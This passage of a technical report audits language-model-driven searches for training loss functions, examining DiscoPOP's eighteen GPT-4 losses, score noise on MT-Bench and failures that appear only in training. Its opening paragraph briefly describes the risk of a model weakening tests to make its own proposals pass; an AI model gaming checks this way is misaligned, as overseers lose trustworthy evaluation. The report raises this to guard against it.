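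The agent also revises a test when it judges a failure to be a false alarm. This makes sense for mature libraries, where the code is usually right. In a loss-function search, the model would be judging its own proposal, and the easiest way to pass would be to weaken the test. It would be safer for the researchers to fix the properties in advance, as in the suite above, and for the model to write generators and suggest extra tests. These extra tests could flag a candidate but not approve it.

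## An audit of eighteen losses from one published search

Earlier sections used selected losses from the DiscoPOP log to illustrate particular faults. This section applies the same checks to every loss in the log, which is a fairer test because it also shows how often a loss fails a check but still trains well. Lu and colleagues published the log, which contains 18 losses proposed by GPT-4. The unit test rejected four of them, and each of the other 14 had one training run and one fitness score. The audit is original to this report, as are its calculations unless the text credits a source.

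The table runs from the highest fitness to the lowest and gives each loss's position in the log. The yardstick is DPO's score of 7.888. The checks are the six tests in the suite from the previous section (gradients, start, minimiser, finite, batch and scale) and a continuity test, which looks for jumps in the loss. The scale test allows differences of 5% here, so the small constants in two of the margin losses do not count as failures. (It cannot run on the certainty-scaled loss, whose value at a margin of zero is zero.)

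| Position | Loss | Check failed | Fitness | Gap to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PADLL | Continuity | 7.941 | +0.05 |
| 11 | Decaying weights | Batch | 7.872 | −0.02 |
| 8 | Temperature-scaled | None | 7.869 | −0.02 |
| 4 | Scaled logistic plus hinge | None | 7.856 | −0.03 |
| 7 | Focal | Scale | 7.841 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Logistic plus hinge | None | 7.738 | −0.15 |
| 1 | Logistic margin | None | 7.709 | −0.18 |
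| 5 | Annealed | Start, scale | 7.669 | −0.22 |
| 13 | Hybrid (PADLL with a margin) | Continuity, scale | 7.613 | −0.28 |
| 6 | Squared logistic | None | 7.601 | −0.29 |
| 17 | Reinforced margin, second version | None | 7.525 | −0.36 |
| 2 | Adaptive margin | Start, minimiser | 7.519 | −0.37 |
| 18 | Certainty-scaled | Start, minimiser | 7.331 | −0.56 |
| 10 | Label-smoothed, second version | Start, minimiser | 6.425 | −1.46 |
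| 9 | Label-smoothed, first version | Unit test (shape) | Not trained | |
| 14 | Triplet | Unit test (missing gradient) | Not trained | |
| 15 | Revised triplet | Unit test (shape) | Not trained | |
| 16 | Reinforced margin, first version | Unit test (shape) | Not trained | |

### What the lowest scores have in common

Only three of the trained losses fail the minimiser test, and they have the three lowest scores. The label-smoothed loss is smallest at a margin that favours the rejected response. The certainty-scaled loss is already at its minimum when training starts. The adaptive-margin loss has no gradient on pairs whose chosen response is already more likely than the rejected one.

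The adaptive-margin loss also fails when raters disagree. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The loss on a verdict for the majority's response is then log 2 at every positive margin, while the loss on a dissenting verdict grows with the margin. The average loss is therefore lowest at a margin of zero, even if only one rater in 20 dissents.

All three losses that fail the minimiser test are among the four lowest of 14 scores, which would happen by chance once in 91 times if the test had nothing to do with fitness. They are also the three lowest, which would happen only once in 364 times, but this result is less reliable because third-lowest place depended on a single grade. The 160 grades add up to 1,203 for the adaptive-margin loss, which is third lowest, and 1,204 for the reinforced-margin loss, which passes every check.

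The same three losses fail the start test, as does the annealed loss, which scored 7.669. The annealed loss and the label-smoothed loss both begin with a reversed slope. The annealed loss has this reversed slope only at margins between about −2.4 and 1.3, and many pairs probably leave that range within a few updates. The label-smoothed loss has it at every margin above −4, so it keeps pushing pairs towards the rejected response until their margins fall to −4. LRML, from another run of the search, has the same starting slope as the annealed loss and almost the same range of reversal, and it scored 7.916.

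### False alarms and misses

The other checks did not predict fitness. PADLL, decaying weights, focal and hybrid fail only the continuity, batch or scale checks, and their average score is 7.82. The six losses that pass every check average 7.72. This is not surprising, since a scale fault matters mainly when someone changes β, and batch order hardly matters with two pairs per processor.

The focal loss is the most surprising of these false alarms because it scored only 0.05 below DPO, even though it stops training each pair very early. GPT-4 adapted it from object detection, where it gives more weight to hard examples. The code multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − σ(ρ))², without β in the weight. At a margin of 5, the slope has fallen to 0.03% of its starting value, compared with 88% for DPO. If 80% of raters prefer a response, the focal loss is smallest at a margin of about 1.2, compared with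 28 for DPO.

Rejecting every candidate that failed a check would have eliminated all seven losses in the catalogue. DBAQL and AQFL fail the batch test, AQL and PFL fail the scale test, PADLL fails the continuity test, and LRML fails the start test. CELL fails the finiteness test, as does the plain exponential loss. The best remaining loss in the log would have been the temperature-scaled one, which is DPO with half the β.

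The checks also missed some low scores. The squared logistic loss is convex, calibrated and correctly sloped, and it scored 7.601. (Its fitness in the log, 7.60062893, equals 1,208.5 divided by 159, so one grade is missing, perhaps because the judge's reply contained no readable number. With that grade, the score would have been between 7.55 and 7.62.)

The reinforced-margin loss has a mistake that the test suite doesn't cover. GPT-4 added the margin to require a wider separation between the two responses, but the code adds 0.1 to the chosen response's change and subtracts 0.1 from the rejected one's, which makes the requirement easier to meet. The mistake changes the input to each logistic term by only 0.005, so it cannot explain a score of 7.525.

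A more likely cause is that this loss treats each response separately instead of comparing the two. The pairwise version of KTO in GPT-4's opening message does the same and scored 7.603 on MT-Bench. But KTO did about as well as DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where Lu and colleagues found that it beat the starting model in 78.8% of comparisons, and DPO in 78.7%. The low MT-Bench scores may therefore be weak evidence about this kind of loss.

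### How noisy the scores are

The log contains no repeated runs, but some of its losses are close enough to one another to serve as accidental repeats:

| Runs compared | Difference in the gradient | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and decaying weights | The two pairs on a processor count 47% and 53% | 7.888 and 7.872 | 0.02 |
| DPO and Hugging Face's released DPO model | None | 7.888 and 7.810 | 0.08 |
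| DPO and logistic margin | At most 0.5% | 7.888 and 7.709 | 0.18 |
| PADLL and hybrid | At most 1%, except at margins from 0 to 0.2 | 7.941 and 7.613 | 0.33 |

The hybrid loss is PADLL with 0.2 subtracted from the margin, which moves u by 0.01. At margins from 0 to 0.2, its gradient is half of PADLL's. Every pair starts in this range, but AdamW cancels a gradient factor that all pairs share, and few pairs are likely to stay in such a narrow range. Training with either loss should therefore produce almost the same model.

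The four runs with DPO or a near copy have a mean of 7.820, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.0196. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.08. For PADLL and the hybrid, the squared deviations add up to 0.328²/2 = 0.0538. Pooling both groups gives

√((0.0196 + 0.0538)/4) ≈ 0.14.

A single score therefore has a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 to 0.14. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times larger, or 0.11 to 0.19. These estimates are rough because they come from so few runs.

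Other researchers have reported noise of a similar size on MT-Bench. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) notes that the same model often gets different grades on the same question. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a gap of 0.243 to be well within the noise for 80 questions and one judge.

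Evidence on how much noise training adds is mixed. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated its DPO runs with three random seeds and found standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between seeds by about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark. If most of the noise in the DiscoPOP log comes from the sampled answers and the judge, a search could reduce it without more training by generating and grading each model's answers several times.

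The next table compares several gaps with this noise:

| Loss | Gap to DPO | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Label-smoothed, second version | −1.46 | 7.6 to 12.8 |
| Certainty-scaled | −0.56 | 2.9 to 4.9 |
| Adaptive margin | −0.37 | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Reinforced margin, second version | −0.36 | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| PADLL | +0.05 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| DBAQL, the best score in the search | +0.09 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

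The label-smoothed loss is clearly worse than DPO, and the certainty-scaled loss probably is. The evidence against the adaptive-margin loss is weaker, because with 14 losses compared against one DPO score, a gap of two standard deviations can easily arise by chance. The seven catalogued losses score 0.01 to 0.09 higher than DPO, but none of these differences can be distinguished from noise. Confirming a difference of 0.09 at two standard deviations would take 7 to 18 runs each of DPO and the other loss, or 56 to 144 GPU-hours in total.

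The catalogued losses also benefited from selection, because they were the best of about 100. Even if only 30 of those 100 were exactly as good as DPO, with scores that varied around 7.82 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the highest of the 30 scores would be about 7.98 on average. DBAQL scored 7.978. The order within the catalogue is also unreliable, since the rank correlation across the seven losses between MT-Bench scores and length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 is −0.25.

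The held-out results for LRML are better evidence than its fitness, because they did not determine which losses entered the catalogue. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 65.2%, compared with 63.3% for DPO. That difference is large relative to the reported standard errors of about 0.3 points, but those evidently leave out the variation between training runs. Hugging Face's DPO model, trained with the same loss, reached only 59.9%, so the gap between the two DPO models is nearly twice LRML's lead. The NeurIPS checklist in the published version by Lu and colleagues refers to the standard errors in the results tables, but the table of MT-Bench scores has none.

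### What GPT-4 learned from the scores

GPT-4 saw the scores without any estimate of their noise, and it drew a conclusion from nearly every one:

| Loss | GPT-4's conclusion | What the scores or the formula show |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic plus hinge | It did slightly better than DPO | It scored 0.15 lower |
| Focal | Emphasising hard pairs has some merit | It scored below DPO |
| Label-smoothed | Label smoothing may not suit RLHF | The code put the minimum on the wrong side |
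| Decaying weights | Emphasising recent samples can help | It beat the best earlier proposal by half a point on one grade |
| Hybrid | The margin may have been too harsh | The margin moved u by 0.01 |
| Reinforced margin | A fixed margin does not help | The margin was tiny and had the wrong sign |

The mistaken conclusion about label smoothing did the most harm. The fitness of 6.425 resulted from a coding error, but GPT-4 dropped the technique for the rest of the log. When Lu and colleagues used the same method for image classification, label smoothing was GPT-4's first idea, and combining it with a squared error led to a significant improvement. A message that the loss was smallest at a margin of −4 would have pointed to the error in the code.

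There is even less evidence for GPT-4's conclusions about margins. It tried fixed margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 and attributed the low score in the last two cases to the margin. A hinge loss at β = 0.05 has a margin of 20, so none of these attempts tested a meaningfully large margin.

Noise probably also led the search away from its best result. After PADLL scored 7.941, GPT-4 called the approach promising and proposed the hybrid. When the hybrid scored 7.613, GPT-4 dropped the approach entirely and turned to triplet losses. Of the last five proposals in the log, three were rejected and the other two scored 7.525 and 7.331. A second run of PADLL would have taken four GPU-hours and shown whether the approach deserved more attention.

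Some of GPT-4's diagnoses were reasonable. One was that the annealed loss might have moved from logistic to hinge too aggressively. This was correct, because the missing β made the change 20 times as abrupt. But GPT-4 did not identify the missing β as the cause, and it omitted β again in the focal loss two proposals later. It also suggested that the squared logistic loss had penalised difficult pairs too much, but it next proposed the focal loss, which was meant to give them more weight.

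Rejecting the three losses that fail the minimiser test would have saved 12 of the 56 GPU-hours used by the 14 runs. The logistic-margin and temperature-scaled losses took another 8 GPU-hours. Those two runs gave GPT-4 little information, but the logistic-margin run is now one of the few indications of how noisy the scores are. A search could measure that noise better in the same GPU time by repeating DPO and labelling the runs as repeats.

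### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit covers 14 of the roughly 100 losses that Lu and colleagues evaluated. They plot the progress of two search runs and print the log of the first. The second run produced CELL and AQL, among others. Of the seven catalogued losses, only PADLL appears in the printed log, so most of the search's successes are missing from the comparison. Each loss also had only one training run, with one model, one dataset and one value of β.

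A more serious problem is that the checks were chosen after the log had been read, and some of their details, such as the random reference values in the start test, were based on it. The odds of 1 in 364 and 1 in 91 are correct only if the tests were fixed in advance, so they overstate the evidence. A proper trial would fix the suite now and apply it to losses that were not used to design it.

### Newer searches that could be audited

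The closest later search is *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which looks for preference losses that train small networks to solve routing and scheduling problems. In each pair of solutions, the preferred one has the lower objective value. Before any training, a program checks that each proposed loss runs fast enough, has finite values and gradients, and stays nearly unchanged when all the objective values are rescaled. It also checks that a proposed weighting of the pairs differs from equal weights, which would help to catch rewritten versions of old methods.

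Another of their checks swaps the two solutions and requires the gradients to change sign. As described, this does not establish that the loss trains the policy to prefer the better solution. The DPO loss passes, but so does log(1 + e^u), which trains the policy to prefer the worse one. GPT-4's faulty label-smoothed loss would also pass if every test margin were between −4 and 4. The check can also reject a sound loss. With the squared loss (u − 1)², the gradient on the originally preferred solution at u = 2 is positive both before and after the swap. Adding the start test would catch log(1 + e^u) and the label-smoothed loss, and reporting a failure instead of rejecting the candidate would avoid discarding the squared loss.

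Gu and colleagues avoided several weaknesses of the DiscoPOP search in their evaluation. They compared each candidate with a baseline trained from the same state, on the same data and for the same time, starting from both an untrained and a partly trained network. They scored solutions by their objective value, such as route length, so they needed no judge. They also tested the two parts of their method separately and together. On routes through 100 cities, the new loss alone shortened the average route by 0.0039, the new weighting alone by 0.0011, and both together by 0.0067. In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 had no comparable way to tell which part of a combined loss had helped.

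Xia and colleagues report more scores but fewer formulas for POISE, a search over reinforcement-learning algorithms. They list results for all 64 algorithms but describe the method behind only about eight from the main search. Among those, SA-GRPO fails the test of adding a constant to all the rewards for a single prompt, and it has the third-lowest score. On the length test, VM-AV-GRPO and MSA-GRPO both favour length, yet they came first and third in the search. VM-AV-GRPO divides the penalty on a valid wrong answer by its relative length, so an answer twice as long as average gets half the penalty. MSA-GRPO also reduces the penalty on long wrong answers and gives long correct answers extra credit.

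The DiscoPOP log is too small to test whether losses that fail a check also do worse on new data. An audit of losses written for DiscoGen, the task generator by Goldie and colleagues, could test this. None of DiscoGen's 14 research areas involves preference pairs, but in several, an agent has to write a loss function. DiscoGen scores the finished algorithm on datasets hidden from the agent, and in the published tests each agent attempted every task three times.

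## Failures that only training reveals

A formula gives the loss for any set of log-probabilities, but it does not determine which log-probabilities training will reach. Those depend on the data, the parameters that all of a network's answers share, the optimiser and the length of training. Whether the trained model then looks good depends on the evaluation. A candidate loss can therefore pass every check on paper and still fail, and some losses that fail the checks train well. (As before, calculations are this report's own unless the text credits a source.)

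### A high score on one benchmark

Lu and colleagues chose their seven catalogued losses by MT-Bench score and then tested them on other tasks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4 or of the model before preference training. For summarisation, they trained new models on about 8,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and tested them on 694 posts. The table gives win rates in per cent with their standard errors:

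| Loss | MT-Bench | Dialogue, against GPT-4 | Dialogue, against starting model | Summaries, against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2 ± 1.0 | 78.7 ± 1.3 | 54.4 ± 1.5 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7 ± 0.9 | 72.1 ± 1.4 | 52.6 ± 1.5 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.1 ± 1.0 | 76.3 ± 1.3 | 46.0 ± 1.5 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1 ± 1.0 | 81.1 ± 1.2 | 55.3 ± 1.5 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6 ± 1.1 | 79.3 ± 1.2 | 49.6 ± 1.5 |
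| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3 ± 0.9 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 50.4 ± 1.5 |
| LRML | 7.916 | 13.2 ± 1.0 | 79.3 ± 1.2 | 53.5 ± 1.5 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 68.3 ± 1.4 | 44.1 ± 1.5 |

If the errors are independent, the difference between two win rates against GPT-4 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. By this measure, PADLL leads DPO by two standard errors and LRML leads it by 1.4 standard errors, while DBAQL trails it by less than half a standard error. Against the starting model, however, DBAQL trails DPO by 6.7 points, or 3.5 standard errors, so DBAQL is probably worse than DPO at dialogue even though it had the best fitness in the search. PFL is clearly weaker than DPO, trailing it by about 10 points in both comparisons with a starting model.

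These errors, like those in the comparison with the starting model, don't include variation between training runs. After a correction for answer length, LRML wins 14.8% of comparisons with GPT-4. Lu and colleagues' own DPO model wins 12.8%, and Hugging Face's wins 14.7%.

More of PADLL's wins than DPO's also seem to come from writing longer summaries. Against summaries written by people, PADLL wins 88.5% of comparisons and DPO wins 88.3%, but correcting for length lowers these figures to 76.1% and 82.8%. Nobody could have predicted this from PADLL's formula, because it only reweights DPO's loss and contains no length term.

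AQFL did well in dialogue, but its summaries were no better than the starting model's. The code offers a partial explanation. AQFL mixes the logistic and hinge losses, and the weight on the logistic loss is σ(0.1 × d), where d is the distance between a pair's margin and a target calculated from the batch. The weight is 95% at a distance of 30 and 62% at a distance of 5. Summaries are short, so their margins probably vary less, and AQFL would then mix the losses differently on each task. However, DPO and the hinge loss both beat the starting model on summaries, so the mixture alone does not explain AQFL's result.

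Measurements taken during training can mislead too. LRML trained a good model despite its poor accuracy on evaluation pairs, and Lu and colleagues note that such results did not correlate strongly with MT-Bench scores. The training library counts a pair as correct if its margin is positive. A pair at LRML's local minimum, where the margin is −2.4, therefore counts as an error even though the model has hardly changed on it. MT-Bench grades answers that the model writes itself, which may be good even when the model is bad at ranking answers it didn't write.

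### The same loss on different data

Alfano and colleagues searched for losses suited to particular faults in the data, using the robot that has to walk without one of its legs. They represented parts of the loss as small neural networks whose output can only increase as their input increases, so no candidate could encourage the robot to make the rejected walk more likely relative to the chosen one. Each step of the search trained 256 robots, each with a slightly different loss, and measured each robot's average reward over 100 walks. If each training run used as much compute as one of DiscoPOP's, a single step would take 1,024 GPU-hours.

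The preference part of the loss had either a fixed logistic shape or a shape chosen by the search. The table shows average rewards over 25 trained robots. The robot that generated the good examples earned a reward of about 3,900.

| Loss | Clean pairs | Mixed-quality pairs | 10% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method in each column | 3,683 ± 78 | 3,117 ± 185 | 3,162 ± 66 | 2,049 ± 33 |
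| Logistic, evolved on mixed quality | 3,206 ± 330 | 3,153 ± 274 | 1,319 ± 714 | −3,967 ± 382 |
| Logistic, evolved on 10% flipped | 3,789 ± 60 | 3,210 ± 60 | 3,813 ± 47 | 3,279 ± 83 |
| Free shape, evolved on mixed quality | 3,560 ± 333 | 3,627 ± 79 | 3,371 ± 410 | 2,681 ± 251 |
| Free shape, evolved on 30% flipped | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,244 ± 55 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,417 ± 82 |

The logistic loss that was evolved on mixed-quality data scored 3,153 on that kind of data and −3,967 when 30% of the labels were wrong. The formula was the same in both cases, so a developer would also have needed to know how many labels were wrong to predict which result to expect.

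Alfano and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuning term protects against wrong labels, but they also write that this term has a low weight in the losses evolved on noisy data and a high weight in those evolved on mixed-quality data. They may have swapped the two, because SimPO, which has no fine-tuning term, collapses in much the same way under 30% noise.

The free-shaped losses reverse the usual weighting of pairs. The one evolved on 30% noise relies on fine-tuning while the chosen example is less likely than the rejected one, and its updates grow as the chosen example becomes the more likely of the two. This worked on the robot but did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues point to over-optimisation, and also note that the robot data only used inputs between about −14 and −8 and that the learned functions are less regular outside that range. A program could have found this second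 problem before the transfer by comparing the range used in the search with the log-probabilities of the new data, which are often hundreds below zero for a whole response.

### Changes that spread through shared parameters

In reinforcement learning, an update based on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce them all. Five of the 63 variants that Xia and colleagues evaluated in POISE's main run scored more than 10 points below GRPO's 47.8. Four of them, including SA-GRPO, show the loss of variety described earlier. Models trained with these four still solved 67% to 73% of the problems in MATH, where the model gives its single most likely answer, compared with 72% for GRPO. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the model has 32 randomly sampled attempts at each problem, they solved only 17% to 27%, compared with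 50% for GRPO.

The worst variant, GCE-GRPO, scored 14.1 and seems to have failed differently. It solved 53% of MATH but none of the 60 invitational problems and only 1.2% of those from another contest, despite 32 attempts at each. Its probabilities seem to have become so spread out that random sampling produced broken text, while the most likely answer often remained correct. If its attempts had instead become identical, it should have solved about as many contest problems as with one attempt at each, and a model that solves half of MATH should solve more than 1.2%. Xia and colleagues do not publish the variant's formula, so the spread-out probabilities are inferred only from the scores.

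A training program can detect either problem before the run finishes. At every update, it can log the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. If entropy falls almost to zero or keeps climbing, the program can stop the run and save the remaining GPU time.

Xia and colleagues also ran a separate branch of the search for algorithms that shorten answers without losing accuracy. DCBE-GRPO adds this term to the advantage of each correct answer:

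λ·(share of answers that are correct)²·(mean length − length)/mean length.

The mean length covers only the correct answers to the same prompt. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and have 300, 400, 500 and 600 words. The shortest gets a bonus of 0.083λ and the longest a penalty of the same size. These signs are right, so the loss would pass a test that lengthened one correct answer. But after training, answers averaged 631 words, a third more than the 474 for GRPO, and the overall score was 27.8.

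DACE-GRPO, from the same branch, has a similar term but measures length in standard deviations and does not square the share of correct answers. In the example, it gives the shortest answer a bonus of 0.67 times its own coefficient. It cut the average length to 336 words and scored 51.7. One might predict from the formulas that DACE-GRPO would shorten answers more than DCBE-GRPO if their coefficients were equal, but not that DCBE-GRPO would lengthen them.

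DCBE-GRPO's length term has a weakness that only matters once training goes wrong. If the share of correct answers drops from seven in eight to two in eight, the squared factor falls from 0.77 to 0.06, and the pressure to shorten answers almost disappears. This could have let a problem grow, but something else must have started it. The algorithm also adjusted entropy during training, and Xia and colleagues say that the length term alone does not explain the failure. Only six of the ten variants in the branch shortened answers.

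### Useful candidates with visible faults

FA-GRPO looks faulty in theory because its fixed penalty for prompts on which every answer is wrong does not favor any valid answer over another. Xia and colleagues' system called this problem "directionless repulsion" and proposed DFR-GRPO, which handles format separately and compares wrong answers by their token entropy. Yet DFR-GRPO scored 49.0, slightly below FA-GRPO's 49.9.

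FA-GRPO solved three more invitational problems than DFR-GRPO, which adds 2.0 points to its overall score, but DFR-GRPO did better on the other four benchmarks, so these results do not show that the repair made things worse. Still, a filter that rejected FA-GRPO for its uniform penalty would have discarded one of the five best algorithms in the search. The penalty may help by making the model less likely to repeat its usual wrong answers to hard problems.

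Another reason for caution is that an algorithm's score did little to predict how good its descendants would be. In each of 21 comparable rounds, POISE kept three algorithms as parents for new ones. The highest-scoring parent had the best eventual descendant in 10 of those rounds, compared with about seven expected by chance. Across pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent had the better descendant in 26 of 50 cases, about what chance would give.

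Of the 33 selected parents that scored below GRPO, 27 had a descendant that scored above it. Some of this would happen by chance, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high. If a parent and ten descendants were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best descendant would beat the parent by about 1.5 points on average. Xia and colleagues describe the evidence as retrospective and do not claim that keeping weak parents caused the later gains.

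Their most striking example is BN-GRPO, which scored well below GRPO but led through AV-GRPO to the best algorithm of the search. A strict rule against depending on other prompts would have rejected BN-GRPO for its batch-wide scaling. But AV-GRPO improved on it partly by undoing that scaling. The search may therefore have gained a diagnosis of a failure from BN-GRPO rather than a good component. A search can keep that benefit without training every faulty candidate by giving the language model access to the rejected code and the reason for rejection.

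In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) ran 75 versions of a search on each of five tasks, such as packing circles and planning routes, and found that the median score of the first 15 candidates could predict a search's best final score. Using part of the budget for independent proposals, then starting the search from the best of them, raised the final scores of three established search systems by 2% to 21%. None of the tasks involved designing a loss. This result and POISE's can both be true, because this one concerns the quality of a whole starting group, while POISE's concerns the choice among three parents that had already survived selection. Together they favour proposing many losses at the start, when formula checks can filter them with very little computation, and being slower to discard a line of work later.

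### Cheaper steps before a full run

Training a toy policy is the fastest way to test some of what the formula leaves out. The four-word model described earlier trains in seconds and shows how shared parameters can move probability to text outside the data. The toy policy has to share parameters across responses, because one with a separate score for each response would miss this failure. A toy policy can show that a failure is possible, but not how large it would be in a language model.

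The robot task costs more and allows a direct test of prediction, because Alfano and colleagues trained seven of the same losses on language models. Three were versions of their own TA-MPO, which begins as fine-tuning on the chosen response and gradually becomes SimPO. If t is the fraction of training completed, the weight on the preference part is t, t² or σ(20(t − 0.75)). The last option switches late, with a weight of only 0.007 at the halfway point. The table lists the losses by their reward on clean robot data, next to their raw AlpacaEval win rates in per cent:

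| Loss | Robot reward | Gemma, DPO Mix data | Gemma, Capybara data | Mistral, DPO Mix data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3,683 | 32.5 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| TA-MPO, t² | 3,625 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| TA-MPO, t | 3,577 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 30.7 | 37.9 | 32.8 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 31.0 |
| TA-MPO, late switch | 3,352 | 35.4 | 39.4 | 41.6 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 28.0 |

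The rank correlations between the robot rewards and the three columns of win rates are 0.25, −0.25 and 0.07, so the robot results were almost useless for ranking these losses on language models. In every column, the three versions of TA-MPO came out in exactly the reverse of their robot order, so a search that picked the best TA-MPO schedule on the robot would have chosen the worst one for language models. The language-model columns agree better with one another, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.86. Seven losses are too few for precise estimates, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

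The robot was more useful for general lessons. It suggested combining fine-tuning with a preference loss that keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses after the chosen one is ahead. The late-switching version had the highest raw win rate in all three settings. Part of that lead may come from the learning rate, which was 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the preference stage of DPO and SimPO but 100 times larger throughout TA-MPO.

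Small language models are closer to the target, but training them doesn't always take much less compute. Lu and colleagues' film-review runs with GPT-2 took about two GPU-hours each, half as much as a run in the main search, and trying nine values of β brought the total to 18 GPU-hours per loss. The runs showed that LRML fails at very low and very high β, which runs at β = 0.05 alone could not have revealed. They were less informative about which loss was best, since LRML was slightly ahead of PADLL on film reviews but PADLL had the higher raw win rate in both dialogue and summarisation.

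Model size can also change the ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports about 240 runs with eight training algorithms, 20 variants of DPO and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 models, up to 7 billion parameters. Changing the DPO variant moved results by about one percentage point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and about 50 for model size. The rankings reversed between model sizes, tasks and ways of scoring the same answers. These runs used synthetic preferences, so human data might give different rankings. If loss functions typically differ by one point, finding the better one takes a large test. At accuracies near 50%, each model would have to answer about 20,000 questions for a one-point gap to reach two standard errors, although comparing the models question by question would reduce that number.

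There is some evidence that short training runs can identify good losses. In their image-classification experiment, Lu and colleagues searched with runs of five passes over the data, and the three best losses also worked in runs of 100 passes and on other network designs. Gu and colleagues also used short runs for the losses that passed their checks, because full training would have made the search impractical. But short runs favour losses that improve quickly at first. They can end before the probability of the chosen responses begins to fall under DPO, and they can penalise a loss like LRML that has to escape a bad start.

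The learning rate affects how well a small run predicts a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested this for choosing training data, using more than 20,000 runs. At standard learning rates, dataset rankings from small and large models matched only roughly, with correlations below 0.75. At much smaller learning rates, the correlations rose above 0.92. Copying this method for loss functions would be risky because margins stay near zero when the learning rate is that small. The runs would mostly measure each loss's slope near zero margin, and LRML would look like a complete failure.

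### Measuring noise before searching

A search for loss functions can also fail because its evaluation is too noisy to detect improvements. This happened in *EvoRank*, which evolved loss functions for ranking hotels in search results and scored them by NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the best items fill the top ten places. Scores rose steadily on the small set of searches used to select losses, but on about 60,000 other searches, the best evolved loss beat its starting loss by only 0.0002. Random search did as well or better, and a standard method with tuned settings beat all of the evolved losses.

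Individual components of the losses changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, while the 95% margin of error was 0.007 to 0.009, so choosing the loss with the highest score mostly selected for luck. Giving the language model expert knowledge made the search for losses faster but did not improve the final losses, and detailed feedback on gradients made no measurable difference. Increasing the number of validation searches from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain that remained on new data.

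The researchers then let the system change the whole ranking program, including its input features. Before spending anything on a language model, they built one candidate by hand from published ideas and required its gain to be at least 2.5 times the noise. The candidate passed with a gain of 0.013. In the search that followed, about 70% of the improvement carried over to new data, and all three runs beat the tuned baseline on ranking quality.

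The DiscoPOP search would have failed this test. Even counting only the standard deviation of a difference between two MT-Bench scores as noise, a known loss would have had to beat DPO by 0.28 to 0.48, and none of the other three losses in GPT-4's opening message beat DPO at all. A better loss could still have existed, but failing the test would have given the researchers a reason to improve the grading before doing 100 training runs.

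Two other papers from 2026 support repeating the evaluation. In *Feedback Over Form*, a search combined small code-writing models into larger systems, and scores fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of using one. The system that did best on repeated tests did not come from the search with the highest original score. The researchers recommend averaging three to five runs per candidate. *Evolution or Illusion?* makes a similar case for repeating whole searches, which researchers usually run once, or at most three times, before comparing methods.

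Training every DiscoPOP candidate three times would have taken about 1,200 GPU-hours instead of 400. Training only the ten best another four times would have added 160. The second plan would miss a good loss with an unlucky first score, but it would stop a loss from winning on one lucky score.

The baseline needs to be tuned as carefully as the proposed loss. *EvoRank* reports that, on the full dataset, one evolved program beat a baseline tuned on the small dataset but lost once the baseline was retuned. The program won again, by 0.4619 to 0.4544, after it was given comparable settings.

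The final test also can't be used to make any earlier choice. Lu and colleagues singled out LRML from seven losses partly because it did well on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could no longer give an unbiased estimate of its quality. *EvoRank* submitted its final program and the tuned baseline once each to the hidden test of an old ranking competition. The evolved program scored 0.5196 and the baseline 0.5140.
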